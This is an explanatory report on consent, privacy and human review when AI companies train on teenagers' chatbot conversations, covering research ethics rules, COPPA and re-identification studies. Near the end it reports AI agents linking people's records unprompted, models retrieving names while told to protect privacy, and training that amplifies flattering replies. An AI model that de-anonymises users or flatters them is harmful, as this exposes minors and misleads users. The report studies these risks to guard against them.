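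### When a board can leave the parent out

Asking a parent sometimes endangers the child. Section 46.408(c) therefore lets a board waive parental permission if a study concerns conditions or groups of children for which requiring permission isn't a reasonable way to protect the participants. The regulation's example is neglected or abused children, and HHS's advisory committee adds research on the well-being of adolescents who haven't told their families about their sexual orientation.

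A board that waives the parent's permission has to protect the children in another way. HHS suggests appointing a child advocate or an assent monitor, depending on the study's risks and the children's age and situation. The waiver can't override other laws, so a company that needs a parent's consent under COPPA still needs it.

This exception applies to studies designed for such children or conditions. A company that trains on every available chat will collect some descriptions of abuse, but it hasn't designed the training to study abused children, and it hasn't appointed anyone to protect them. It can't use the exception just because asking some parents would be awkward.

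### A child's refusal under international guidelines

International guidelines give a child's refusal somewhat more weight than the US rules do. The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans*, published in 2016 by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), also require a parent's permission and the child's assent. But under these guidelines, a child too immature to assent may still make a "deliberate objection", which is different from a baby crying at a needle. Researchers must respect that objection unless the child needs treatment that is available only through the study and both the doctor and the parent consider it the best medical option. The US rules don't require assent once a board finds that the children's abilities are too limited for them to be consulted.

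The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) covers medical research, including research on identifiable data. It directs researchers to seek assent from anyone who can give it, in addition to a representative's consent, and to respect a refusal. It omits the medical exception in the CIOMS guidelines. That difference could matter a great deal to a child with cancer, but not to a chatbot user, because training a model on someone's chats can't treat an illness.

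Under the CIOMS guidelines, the agreement of a teenager approaching adulthood may also be ethically equivalent to an adult's consent. The guidelines then describe the parent's part as "co-consent", although the law still treats the teenager's agreement as assent. For studies that won't benefit the participants, researchers should usually work with adults first if the problem affects adults too. A chatbot company following this approach would check whether adults' chats about family quarrels were good enough before asking for teenagers' chats.

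Neither document binds a company building a chatbot, but they show that an adult's permission doesn't normally override a child's refusal, even in medicine, where the child may have much more to gain from taking part.

### Whether a 15-year-old can understand the choice

The best-known evidence on when children can make such choices comes from Dutch hospitals. *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2014) reported on 161 patients aged 6 to 18, with an average age of 10.6. All were eligible for actual studies, so their decision about taking part was a real one. The researchers adapted an interview designed for adults, which measures how well a person can understand the study, appreciate what it would mean for them, reason about whether to take part, and express a choice. They compared the results with experts' judgements of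 whether each child was competent to decide.

Children younger than 9.6 were unlikely to be competent, and those older than 11.2 probably were. About 90% of the competent children were older than 9.6, and about 90% of the others were younger than 11.2. The best single cutoff was 10.4 years, but it still misclassified 19% of the competent children and 16% of the others.

*Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2015) reports that age explained more than half of the variation in children's competence, and intelligence about another eighth. The researchers found no sign that riskier decisions required more competence, but only 16 children faced a decision in the highest risk group. Parents were readier than the experts to consider a child competent. Of the 60 children whom the experts judged incompetent and whose parents gave an opinion,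 33 had parents who thought they could decide.

A pilot study on genetic testing, *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children’s Competence to Consent*, found similar ages, 10.0 and 11.8. But *Medical staff’s sense of awareness of informed consent for adolescent cancer patients* describes a study of 12 children aged 7 to 12 with attention or behaviour disorders. Clinicians judged every child competent, while the same type of interview rated none of them competent. The sample was tiny, and the children were younger than most chatbot users, but the result shows how much a finding of competence can depend on the method.

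A 15-year-old is well above all these ages, so it would be hard to argue that they are too young to understand a request about training. But the Dutch children heard a structured explanation in a 15-to-20-minute interview, often about a study related to their own illness. A company that shows a teenager one line on a settings page can't assume the teenager understands as well as those children did.

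The teenager's state of mind matters too. The policy paper *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (Hein, De Vries and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes decisions made calmly from those made under strong emotion, when people rely more on intuition. Decisions about joining a study are usually made calmly, because there is time to think and talk to parents. A request for training data that pops up while a teenager is describing a quarrel would lose that advantage.

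The same paper recommends asking both parent and child for full consent from the age of 12, and assessing children individually between 10 and 12. The researchers want other teams to replicate their findings. They warn that teenagers' values may still change, and that adolescents generally can't fully appreciate the long-term consequences of their choices until about 21. Training on a chat is a long-term use because the company may be unable to remove the chat's influence from a finished model. Taken together, these points support involving a parent at 15 without letting the parent decide alone.

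### What families know about chatbot data

Being able to understand a choice doesn't help if nobody has explained it. Only about a quarter of the children in the Common Sense Media survey were sure that chatbots might train on what they say. *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (Alzahrani and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work finding that children as young as six see the importance of privacy, but think of risks from people, such as strangers, rather than from what companies do with data. A teenager might therefore worry that a parent will read a chat about a quarrel and never consider that a company might train on it.

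Many parents don't know that the conversations exist. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) cites a survey in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares what parents and teenagers write about AI companions on Reddit, argues that the two groups' accounts differ according to what parents can see.

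Parents who do know about the chatbot may still misjudge the data it collects. *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024) drew on Reddit posts and interviews with 13 US parents and 7 teenagers. It found that parents had misconceptions about what these tools collect and underestimated how sensitive teenagers' disclosures were. In the Reddit posts, teenagers mentioned emotional support more than any other use. The interview sample was small and people who post online about chatbots aren't typical, so neither source shows how common these mistakes are. But a parent who pictures only homework questions may agree to training without realising that it covers conversations about the family.

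### How a company verifies a parent's consent

COPPA's main test for a method of verifiable parental consent is whether it is reasonably calculated to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* lists nine methods that meet it:

- a signed form that the parent returns by post, fax or scan
- a payment by card or another system that notifies the account holder of each transaction
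- a call to a free telephone number with trained staff
- a video call with trained staff
- a check of the parent's government ID against a database
- multiple-choice questions that a child of 12 or under in the household couldn't reasonably answer
- a photo ID that software compares with a picture of the parent's face and trained staff confirm
- an email with a further step, such as a later confirmation
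- a text message with a further step

A company may use the email and text methods only if it doesn't disclose the child's data. An email and a confirmation can therefore be enough for in-house training, but a company that passes the chats to another developer needs a stronger method.

Companies and industry groups can propose other methods to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has 120 days to decide. The FTC approved the face-matching method this way in 2015. According to Biometric Update's *FTC approves facial recognition to verify parental consent under COPPA*, the Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer group, objected that the method didn't verify that the adult was the child's parent. That objection applies to every method on the list. A passport can prove who an adult is, and a card payment suggests that an adult is involved, but neither shows the adult's relationship to the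 child. An older brother with his own bank card could pass several of these checks.

Even a perfect identity check wouldn't show that the parent understood what they were agreeing to. COPPA requires the company to send a clear notice, but not to check that the parent has read it. A report by the US privacy think tank FPF (2023) says that guardians often don't know what verifiable parental consent is or why it exists. It describes children asking for permission while their parents are cooking or driving. A parent in that position could pass the identity check and agree without giving the request much thought.

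*A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) describes Buddy AI, an app for children under 12. The Children's Advertising Review Unit, an industry watchdog, found that the app had collected children's data without notifying parents directly or getting verifiable consent. The company changed its practices only after the watchdog examined them.

COPPA also has no equivalent of assent. A parent can agree to the use of an 11-year-old's chats without anyone asking the child. A parent may refuse further use of the data at any time, but the company may then generally end the child's service. In research, people can normally refuse or withdraw without losing anything they were otherwise entitled to.

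### How current controls compare

Researchers who collect teenagers' chatbot conversations already ask both the parent and the child. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) used 253 Character.ai conversations donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21. The researchers obtained parental consent and the young people's assent, then showed eight extracts to parents and experts. Companies that train models on such conversations use the same sort of data in a much less visible way.

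OpenAI's setting for linked accounts falls short of this standard on both permission and assent. Training is on by default, so an unchanged setting shows only that nobody objected. A teenager who sends or accepts an invitation to link accounts is agreeing to parental controls in general, not specifically to training. The linking steps OpenAI describes use an email address or phone number, and none checks that the adult is the teenager's parent.

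The parent can turn training off, but a linked teenager can refuse only by unlinking the accounts. Unlinking alerts the parent and ends the safety notifications the parent receives, including those about serious self-harm concerns. Under the research rules, a 15-year-old's refusal would normally be enough. A teenager shouldn't have to give up the protection of safety notifications, and perhaps explain the decision at home, to keep a chat out of training.

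Google's setting for teenagers' own accounts is closer to assent because the teenager has to turn it on. However, the same switch also controls other features, and no parent takes part in the decision.

Shared accounts weaken all of these settings. Alzahrani and Sharma interviewed 8 young people, 13 parents and 10 teachers in Saudi Arabia and analyzed social media posts. They found that some families shared one account to save money, and that some people shared accounts with strangers. So the person who agreed to training may not be the person who typed the message.

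The table compares what a company or researcher can show after each procedure.

| Procedure | Is the adult the parent? | Did the parent understand? | Did the child agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research permission and assent | Usually likely from contact with the family; no set identity check | The researcher must explain the study, but need not test understanding | Yes, unless the board sets assent aside |
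| COPPA: ID check or face match | Shows identity, not parenthood | Notice only | Not asked |
| COPPA: phone or video call | Staff can ask, but may have no proof | Staff could check, but don't have to | Not asked |
| COPPA: payment, signed form or knowledge questions | Suggests an adult | Notice only | Not asked |
| COPPA: email or text with a further step | Shows access to an account or phone | Notice only | Not asked |
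| Linked ChatGPT accounts | No check described | Not tested | Not asked about training |
| Google's setting for a teenager's own account | No parent involved | No parent involved | Yes, but together with other features |

COPPA's stronger methods give more certainty about who the adult is than the research procedure does. A company could combine them with the explanation and the child's own answer that research requires.

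### A request the company could use

The following wording is for a 15-year-old with a personal account. It would work only where the law lets a company train with consent, and California law probably won't allow that from July 2027.

> **Can we use your chats to build future chatbots?** You don't have to agree. If you say no or don't answer, we won't use your chats for the things below, and your chatbot will work exactly as it does now. You can answer each question separately. **(1)** Can we train new models on what you type and the replies you get? We try to remove names, but someone who knows you might still recognise a story about you or your family. *No / Yes* **(2)** Can we use your thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach models which replies to give? This could change the replies that millions of other people get. Rating a reply won't let us train on your words unless you also say yes to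 question 1. *No / Yes* **(3)** Can we use your chats to test new models before we release them? *No / Yes* **(4)** Can our staff or contractors read your chats for the uses you agreed to? They won't know you, but they will see what you wrote. *No / Yes* If you say yes to anything, we'll ask your parent or guardian too. They'll see these questions and your answers, but not your chats. If you don't want us to contact them, you can choose no for everything. We need a yes from both of you, and either of you can change your answer at any time in settings. If either of you switches to no, we'll stop using your chats from then on, but we may not be able to undo what a finished model has already learned. Whatever you answer, we may still check a chat if we think someone is in danger.

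The parent would see the same four questions with a different introduction. It would explain that teenagers use chatbots for personal matters as well as homework, that the chats may mention the parent or other relatives, that the parent won't be able to read them, and that refusing won't affect the teenager's account. The company would also need to check that it had reached a parent. For a 15-year-old, a video call or passport scan would probably collect more information than the decision justifies. An email with a confirmation might be enough, since an impostor still couldn't override the teenager's refusal.

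The company should not pre-select an answer, and in New York it has to make refusal the most prominent option. It should ask at a quiet moment, such as when the teenager opens the settings page, and never during a conversation. It could add a short check, based on the Dutch interviews, that asks the teenager what would happen if they said no and who else might be affected if they said yes. If many teenagers got the answers wrong, the company would need to rewrite the request before relying on anyone's consent.

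The settings page would hold the parent's and the child's current answers. *A Privacy by Design Framework* calls this "dynamic consent", meaning that people can give, review and withdraw their agreement over time. The company could ask again if it wanted to use the chats in a new way, but if a teenager has refused, it shouldn't keep asking until they give in.

A company could reasonably worry that few families would complete all this. Some parents would never answer, and teenagers whose parents had little time or poor English would drop out more often. The remaining chats would come disproportionately from families who communicate well, so they would be a poor basis for learning about quarrels. Companies could reduce this bias by translating the request and paying for separate, properly supervised studies. Treating silence as agreement would enlarge the sample only by including people who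 had never made a choice.

One could also argue that a 15-year-old who understands the request should be able to decide alone, as New York's law allows. The evidence on competence supports this, and asking a parent takes away some of the teenager's privacy. The reasons for asking a parent as well are that training is hard to undo and the teenager gains little from agreeing. A teenager who finds involving a parent too intrusive can refuse and lose little, whereas one who needed a parent's permission for medical treatment might lose a great deal.

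### When the chat is about the parent

If the 15-year-old has been complaining about their mother, asking the mother for permission creates a conflict of interest. She might say no to protect her own reputation, or want to know what her child has said. Showing her the chat would betray the teenager's confidence, but without seeing it she can't make an informed decision about that particular chat, even though it contains information about her.

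The request above avoids revealing any conversation by asking about the whole account in advance. The mother learns that her child uses the chatbot and is willing to share chats, but not that there was a quarrel. This is probably safe in most families. If a parent is violent or controlling, even the request could prompt questions the teenager is afraid to answer, so the teenager has to be able to stop the request before the company sends it.

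The CIOMS guidelines list research on domestic violence, child abuse, sexuality and drug use among the cases where a young person could face questioning, intimidation or physical harm if a parent knew the study's topic. A committee may then waive the parent's permission and involve an independent advocate, or let the young person choose a relative, trusted friend or family doctor to represent them.

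That arrangement would suit a study of how chatbots respond to teenagers who describe abuse. Requiring a parent's permission would exclude many of the teenagers the study was meant to help, and other data might not answer the question. An independent board could examine the plan, and an advocate could make sure each teenager understood it and felt free to refuse.

Routine training doesn't have the same justification, because the company can leave these chats out and use invented scenarios instead, as Anthropic did for relationship advice. The safest rule would be to exclude conversations about family conflict from routine training, even if both the parent and the teenager agreed to the general request. A filter would miss some of these conversations and remove some harmless ones, so the company should also let users mark any chat as off limits.

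Children under 13 have less privacy from their parents because COPPA gives a parent the right to review the personal information a service has collected from their child, with no exception for conversations about the parent. A company therefore can't promise a 12-year-old that a parent will never see a chat about a quarrel. Before the child starts typing, it should explain in plain words that a parent may be able to read the chat. Keeping chats longer for training also extends the time during which a parent can ask to read them.

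## Reusing stored chats and letting people read them

Asking families for consent covers only the chats a teenager writes afterward. A company that starts asking today also holds months or years of older chats from users who never saw the request. Using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for is called secondary use. US research rules allow a lot of secondary use without new consent, even when the data came from children. Those rules rely heavily on removing names, which protects a chat much less than it protects a table of test scores. Someone may also read a chat before identifying details are removed.

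### The exemption for existing records

Section 46.104(d)(4) of the Common Rule, in the text published by HHS, exempts secondary research on identifiable private information if it meets any one of these conditions:

- The information is publicly available.
- The researcher records it so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, doesn't contact them and won't re-identify them.
- It is health information, and federal health privacy rules already govern the research.
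- A federal agency is doing the research, or someone is doing it for one, with information the government collected for other purposes and protects under federal privacy laws.

The conditions about health records and federal agencies will rarely fit a chatbot company, but the one about public availability occasionally might. King and colleagues report that OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared with others, until a public backlash, and that Amazon did the same with chats from Nova, without the user's name. If the 15-year-old had sent a friend a link to the conversation about the quarrel and a search engine had indexed it, a researcher could argue that the conversation was public, even though the teenager meant it only for the friend.

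Most researchers would rely on the condition about how they record the information. They may see the account name on a chat, as long as nothing in their own dataset can be traced back to it. Replacing the name with a code isn't enough. Marshall University's *Guide For Coded Private Information or Biological Specimens* states that researchers who start with identifiable records and record them in coded form can't use the exemption. The guide quotes an older version of the rule, but the current text also doesn't allow identifiers linked to the subjects. A company that puts a code on each chat so it can find and delete the chat later would probably not qualify.

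The exemption applies to children on the same terms as adults, but HHS removes a different exemption, for surveys and interviews, when the subjects are children. As a result, a university researcher who wanted to ask the 15-year-old five questions about family quarrels would need a board's approval, while one who copied the teenager's stored account of a quarrel, without names, might need neither the parent's permission nor the teenager's assent.

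The two are usually treated differently because studying old records doesn't involve the child again. But a chat is closer to an interview than to most records. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search log is a list of queries, whereas an assistant asks follow-up questions and the user adds detail with each answer. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* warns that a friendly manner can lead children to share too much. A teenager may therefore tell a chatbot things that a review board would never have let an interviewer ask about.

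### Broad consent

Researchers who want to keep identifiable records can ask for broad consent, which covers storage and future research without naming each study. For a child, that normally means asking a parent and the child.

The researchers must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. They must also describe the information and say whether they might share it, what kinds of institutions might use it, and how long they may keep it, which can be indefinitely. Unless they plan to give people details of each study, they must warn them that they won't get those details and might have refused some of the studies if asked. Before a study uses the records, a review board checks that it falls within what people agreed to.

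The label of OpenAI's setting "Improve the model for everyone" would not meet this standard alone, because it doesn't mention contractors or other companies.

Once someone refuses broad consent, a board can't waive consent for storing or using their identifiable information. This gives a refusal force, but it also favours institutions that never ask, because a board can still grant them a waiver. The exemption has no such bar, so researchers could apparently still use the records of someone who had refused if they removed the names. A company that wanted to respect a teenager's refusal would apply it to old chats as well, with or without names.

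### When a board may waive consent

Section 46.116(f) lets a board waive consent if a study meets five conditions, and a board can waive parental permission and assent on the same grounds. A study that reuses teenagers' stored chats would meet some of these conditions much more easily than others.

The research must involve no more than minimal risk. A board might accept that reusing homework questions meets this standard, but a leak of conversations about self-harm, sexuality or violence at home could do a teenager lasting damage. A company would therefore have to know what its stored chats contained before it could claim that the risk was minimal.

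The research must also be impracticable without the waiver, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. Emory IRB's *Waiver or Alteration of HIPAA*, written for a parallel waiver that covers health records, explains that "practicable" means possible, not convenient, and that asking someone who is available is usually practicable. A chatbot company can ask the 15-year-old in the app the next time they open it, but it has a better case for a waiver when the account has been abandoned.

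If the study uses identifiable information, it must be impracticable to do without that information. Training doesn't require a teenager's name or email address, so the company would have to remove them. The company might reply that a teenager's story would be useless for training without its details. It would then be conceding that the chats can identify people even without names, which would also undermine any claim to the exemption.

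The waiver must not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. New York gives teenagers a legal right to decide about uses such as training, and the Common Rule leaves such state laws in force. A board could hardly find that a waiver removing that choice does not adversely affect their rights.

Whenever appropriate, the researchers must give people relevant information after the study. This is the easiest condition to meet, since a message in the app would be enough. But if the company can message people in the app, it could also have asked for their consent before the study.

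A waiver is therefore more plausible for a limited study of old, inactive accounts than for routine training on current users' chats. The 15-year-old still uses the account that holds the conversation about the quarrel, so a board would have little reason to let researchers skip asking for consent.

### Newborn blood samples in Texas and Minnesota

American parents have already sued over the reuse of material collected from their children. States take a few drops of blood from nearly every newborn to test for rare diseases, and many keep the leftover dried blood, which is valuable for research. Texas began storing its samples indefinitely in 2002 without asking parents. Five parents sued in 2009, and the state settled that December by agreeing to destroy more than five million samples. Two months later, the Texas Tribune reported that the state had given about 800 samples to a military laboratory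 for a forensic DNA database.

Texas changed its law in 2009 to let parents opt out of sample storage, and again in 2011 to require their agreement before the state could keep samples for research.

Nine families sued in Minnesota, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that a genetic privacy law covered the samples. The health department therefore needed written consent to keep or use them after screening, unless another law provided otherwise. The state later destroyed more than a million samples. In 2014, however, the legislature let the health department store new samples indefinitely unless parents objected.

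In December 2014, Congress made federally funded research on newborn blood spots count as research on human subjects, even if the samples carried no names, and stopped review boards from waiving parents' permission. Those requirements lapsed when the revised Common Rule took effect in 2018.

This case closely resembles the reuse of stored chats. The states collected the blood for a purpose that helped the child, and researchers then found other low-risk uses that could help other children. Many parents might have agreed if someone had asked. Because Texas didn't ask, it lost the whole collection, including samples from families who would have been happy to contribute. The forensic database also shows how different a later use can be from the first when nobody has to describe it to a parent.

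Texas ended up with opt-in and Minnesota with opt-out, so the precedent doesn't settle which is right. It does show that complying with federal research rules may not protect an institution from state law or public anger. A chatbot company also has less room for error, since it can't undo training as easily as Texas destroyed its samples.

### What a chat reveals without names

Suppose the 15-year-old wrote that their mother, the only vet in town, had taken them off the swimming team for skipping their grandfather's funeral to race. Software that masks names would leave the message unchanged because it contains none, but every swimmer on the team would know who wrote it.

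Automated tools for removing personal details miss some of them. The creators of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, used such tools to remove names and email addresses. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), later studies found that sensitive details remained, and the creators took steps to remove those too. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) presents a tool for finding personal details and warns against relying on it alone because it can miss some.

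The larger problem is that a chat can still identify someone after a tool has found every name. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews about people's use of AI at work, based on real people who had described themselves publicly online. They asked AI models, most of which could search the web, to identify each person. To test defences, they masked named entities, such as people and places, in 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. At least one model still identified the right person in 85.3% of them. The masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, because ordinary phrases about a person's role, project and dates carried most of the identifying information.

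That figure comes from interviews that the researchers chose because a model could solve them. Wen and Li also tested 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in redacted form, and verified 43 matches (3.4%). Nobody outside Anthropic can check those matches against the participants' true identities, but 3.4% is probably the better guide to the rate in an ordinary collection. Even a much lower rate would expose a lot of people in a collection of ten million chats.

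Identifying people this way is also cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, after removing the links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than most.

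There is less evidence on ordinary conversations with chatbots. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from at most 12 users, and it correctly named one person by combining clues about their workplace, research topic, location and career dates. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group. This shows that an agent can identify someone from masked conversations, but not how often that happens.

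Unlike the people in these studies, most 15-year-olds have no publications or professional profiles for an agent to find, so a stranger with a search engine might well fail to identify them. But a teenager has more to fear from people nearby, because a classmate, teacher or parent who came across the story about the vet and the swimming team could recognize the teenager without searching online.

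Text can also reveal things about people without identifying them. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories that 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had agreed to donate. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the messages. The researchers removed the messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked a model to infer three traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

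Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It misidentified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical questions with men, and it didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. So redaction can leave some people exposed and others misdescribed. Both could happen to teenagers if a company sorted their "anonymous" chats by inferred sex or nationality.

Some redaction methods work better than masking names. Wen and Li trained a small model to find the combinations of details that had helped the attackers. Removing those passages changed 2.64% of the characters and cut the attackers' average success rate from 75.1% to 35.1%. Masking names cut it only to 62.0%. Replacing true details with false ones worked about as well as removing them, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Both methods damage the text. In the swimming story,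 redaction would have to remove the vet, the team and the funeral, leaving little more than a teenager's argument with their mother.

The Common Rule requires the agencies that apply it to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years with experts on re-identification. A researcher who judged in 2018 that nobody could "readily" identify the author of a chat was assuming that it would take skill and patience. That assumption is no longer safe, because identifying someone now costs a few dollars.

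### What companies say they remove

Of the six companies whose policies King and colleagues studied in 2025, Microsoft made the most specific promise to de-identify data before training. It removes information such as names, phone numbers, postal and email addresses, device and account identifiers, and sensitive personal data. It also removes metadata from images and blurs faces. OpenAI and Anthropic indicated that they might de-identify data but did not commit to always doing so. Amazon, Google and Meta did not say whether they de-identified personal data before training.

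Even if Microsoft removed everything it promises to remove, a detail like "the only vet in town" would probably remain, since occupations aren't on its list. Removing identifiers is worth doing because it prevents the most basic leaks, including some in which a model repeats a name from its training text. But a teenager's life story still belongs to someone after the identifiers are gone, and a company shouldn't use their removal as a reason not to ask for agreement.

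### What users learn about human reviewers

Google says its reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a subset of Gemini chats. They judge whether replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google says it disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to the outside companies, and it warns users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

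Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. It also keeps related data such as language, device type, location information and feedback. A 15-year-old could delete a conversation from their account the next morning, but a copy that a reviewer had read might remain until they were 18.

Turning off Keep Activity stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve Google's services, unless the user sends feedback. Google sends feedback and the chats around it to specially trained teams. It says human review is necessary to identify, address and report problems, and that the law sometimes requires it. If a thumbs-up counts as feedback, giving one could let a reviewer read a day's conversations. Users can't turn off the human review that Google uses to protect itself, its users and the public.

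OpenAI also mentioned human review for training in the policies King and colleagues studied, and warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want others to see. That warning does little to help a teenager who opened the chatbot because they had something private to say.

The details that reviewers see can be more personal than such notices suggest. In 2025, Business Insider interviewed contract workers who reviewed Meta AI chats. As King and colleagues describe the article, the workers routinely had access to information that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown. These accounts come from some of the workers on one company's projects, so they show that contractors can see details users might expect a company to remove before review, but not how common the problem is across the industry.

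### Reading to protect a child

OpenAI also uses human readers to review safety concerns when a teenager's account is linked to a parent's. If its systems flag a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, specially trained reviewers assess it before OpenAI alerts the parent. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may list sources of help, but it includes no part of the conversation. Alerts about violence may follow a different review process.

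Reading a chat because a child may be in danger is easier to justify than reading it to improve a model. It is meant to help the child who wrote the chat, and it can't wait for a parent to answer an email. A person can also catch a false alarm, such as a teenager quoting song lyrics, before it frightens a parent. A company therefore doesn't need new consent each time, though it should tell teenagers in advance that someone may read a chat if they seem to be in danger.

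The justification covers only what the child's safety requires. A safety reviewer needs the worrying passage and enough of the surrounding chat to understand it, not the teenager's whole history. The company needs to be able to trace the account so that it can help. Once it has dealt with the concern, it should delete the reviewer's copy, except for what the law requires it to keep. It shouldn't move the chat into a general training set just because someone has already read it. OpenAI's guide to parental controls doesn't specify how long OpenAI keeps the reviewers' records.

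### Reading to improve the model

Having a reviewer read a teenager's chat to rate the replies for quality doesn't help the teenager, and it isn't urgent, so the company has time to ask for consent. The company should use a minor's chat this way only if the teenager and a parent have agreed to human reading as well as to training, because someone may accept software processing their words and still hate the idea of a stranger reading them.

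Even with consent, a reviewer needs very little information. To judge whether a reply was flattering, for example, they need the message and the reply, with identifying details removed from both, but not the user's account, location or earlier chats. Reviewers should have signed confidentiality agreements, work on systems that block copying, and be able to skip a chat if they think they know the writer. A few weeks is usually long enough to rate a reply and check the rating. Google's three-year retention period may help it investigate later complaints, but that is a long time to keep a teenager's description of a family quarrel for quality control.

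The table sets out a standard based on these arguments.

| | Reading to protect the child | Reading to improve the model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Clear notice in advance | Specific agreement from the teenager and a parent |
| Who may read | A small team trained in child safety | Vetted reviewers bound to confidentiality |
| What they see | The worrying passage and its context, with a way to trace the account | A short extract without identifying details |
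| How long the company keeps it | Until it has dealt with the concern, plus any period the law requires | A few weeks |
| Signs of abuse | The team assesses the danger and acts | The reviewer stops and passes the chat to the safety team |

### When a reader finds abuse

A reviewer rating replies may open a chat in which a child describes being beaten. Disconnecting chats from accounts stops the reviewer from learning who the child is, but it can also stop anyone from helping. The company should therefore keep a way to reconnect a chat to its account for as long as reviewers can read the chat, and only the safety team should be able to use it. A second person should approve each reconnection, and the company should log it.

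US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. The duty to report other abuse depends on the state. Many states place it on particular professions, such as teachers and doctors. In Texas, anyone with reasonable cause to believe that someone is abusing a child must report it. A contractor in another country is unlikely to know these differences, so the company has to tell reviewers to pass any chat that suggests abuse immediately to trained staff, who decide whether the law requires a report.

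Those staff shouldn't automatically alert a parent, because the parent may be the abuser. OpenAI's guide describes alerts that go to the linked parent, but not what its reviewers do when a conversation suggests the parent is the danger. Under a safer procedure, staff would hold back the alert, show the teenager how to reach a helpline or another trusted adult, and contact the authorities if the danger is serious or the law requires it. Staff also need to recognise an ordinary row. If the 15-year-old's mother had shouted and taken away a phone, a visit from child protection officers could do more harm than the row itself.

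### Whether software could do the reading

A company could avoid many of these problems by using software to analyse the chats. Software can sort millions of conversations by topic, flag possible self-harm and grade replies for flattery without any stranger learning what a teenager said. It can probably do much routine quality control as well as human readers can, and where it gets the same result, a company has no good reason to have people read minors' chats.

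People still need to check the software, though. The statistics from the model that mistook half of the women for men would have looked reliable if the researchers hadn't known the right answers. For the same reason, Anthropic had people read some conversations in its study of how people use Claude. Checkers can avoid reading minors' chats without consent by using invented conversations, adults' chats, or a small sample from families who have agreed to human reading.

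Automated analysis can invade privacy too. Human reviewers read only some chats, but software can examine all of them and build a profile of every user. An AI agent may even identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents ordinary business questions about two small tables that had one person in common. Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. Telling the agents to protect privacy cut the average rates to 7% and zero, respectively, but made the agents somewhat worse at the task.

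Telling an agent not to identify anyone may control what it reports better than what it looks up. When Wen and Li gave models this instruction, the models often withheld the name, but in 37% of those cases they had already retrieved it from the web. A company that uses AI to analyse teenagers' chats should therefore block the AI's access to the web and to other customer records, rather than rely on a privacy instruction alone.

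Decisions about a particular child are the hardest to leave to software. A mistaken topic label barely affects anyone, but a mistaken alert could lead a parent to believe wrongly that their child is suicidal, or cause an innocent family to be reported to the authorities. A trained person should read the relevant part of the chat before such decisions are made. That person would normally never see the 15-year-old's quarrel, and software could test whether the reply was flattering without anyone reading about the mother.

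## Deciding whether minors' ratings may shape the model

Training on a 15-year-old's thumbs-up can change how the chatbot talks to everyone, even if nobody reads the chat. The company therefore needs to know how minors' ratings would change the model and whether a family's agreement is enough to justify using them.

### How ratings become behaviour

Developers often fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies, so that its scores, or rewards, account for those choices as well as possible. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of replies A and B, then

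P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

How often people choose each reply depends only on the gap between the rewards. If the gap is zero, they choose each reply half the time. A developer who knows the share p of people who prefer A can calculate the gap as the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

In an invented example, one reply candidly tells the 15-year-old that both sides may have been at fault, and the other flatters. Adults prefer the candid reply 60% of the time, which gives it a reward lead of 0.41. Minors prefer it only 30% of the time. If minors give a tenth of the ratings, 57% of all ratings favour the candid reply and its lead shrinks to 0.28. The lead disappears when minors give a third of the ratings, and above that share the flattering reply has the higher reward.

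Training can magnify these differences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a standard form of training that multiplies the model's original odds of giving one reply rather than another by exp(β × gap), where β measures how strongly the training pushes the model towards high rewards. The table continues the example with β set at 5 and a model that originally gave the two replies equally often.

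| Minors' share of ratings | Ratings that favour candour | Reward gap | Candid replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| 10% | 57% | 0.28 | 80% |
| 20% | 54% | 0.16 | 69% |
| One third | 50% | 0 | 50% |
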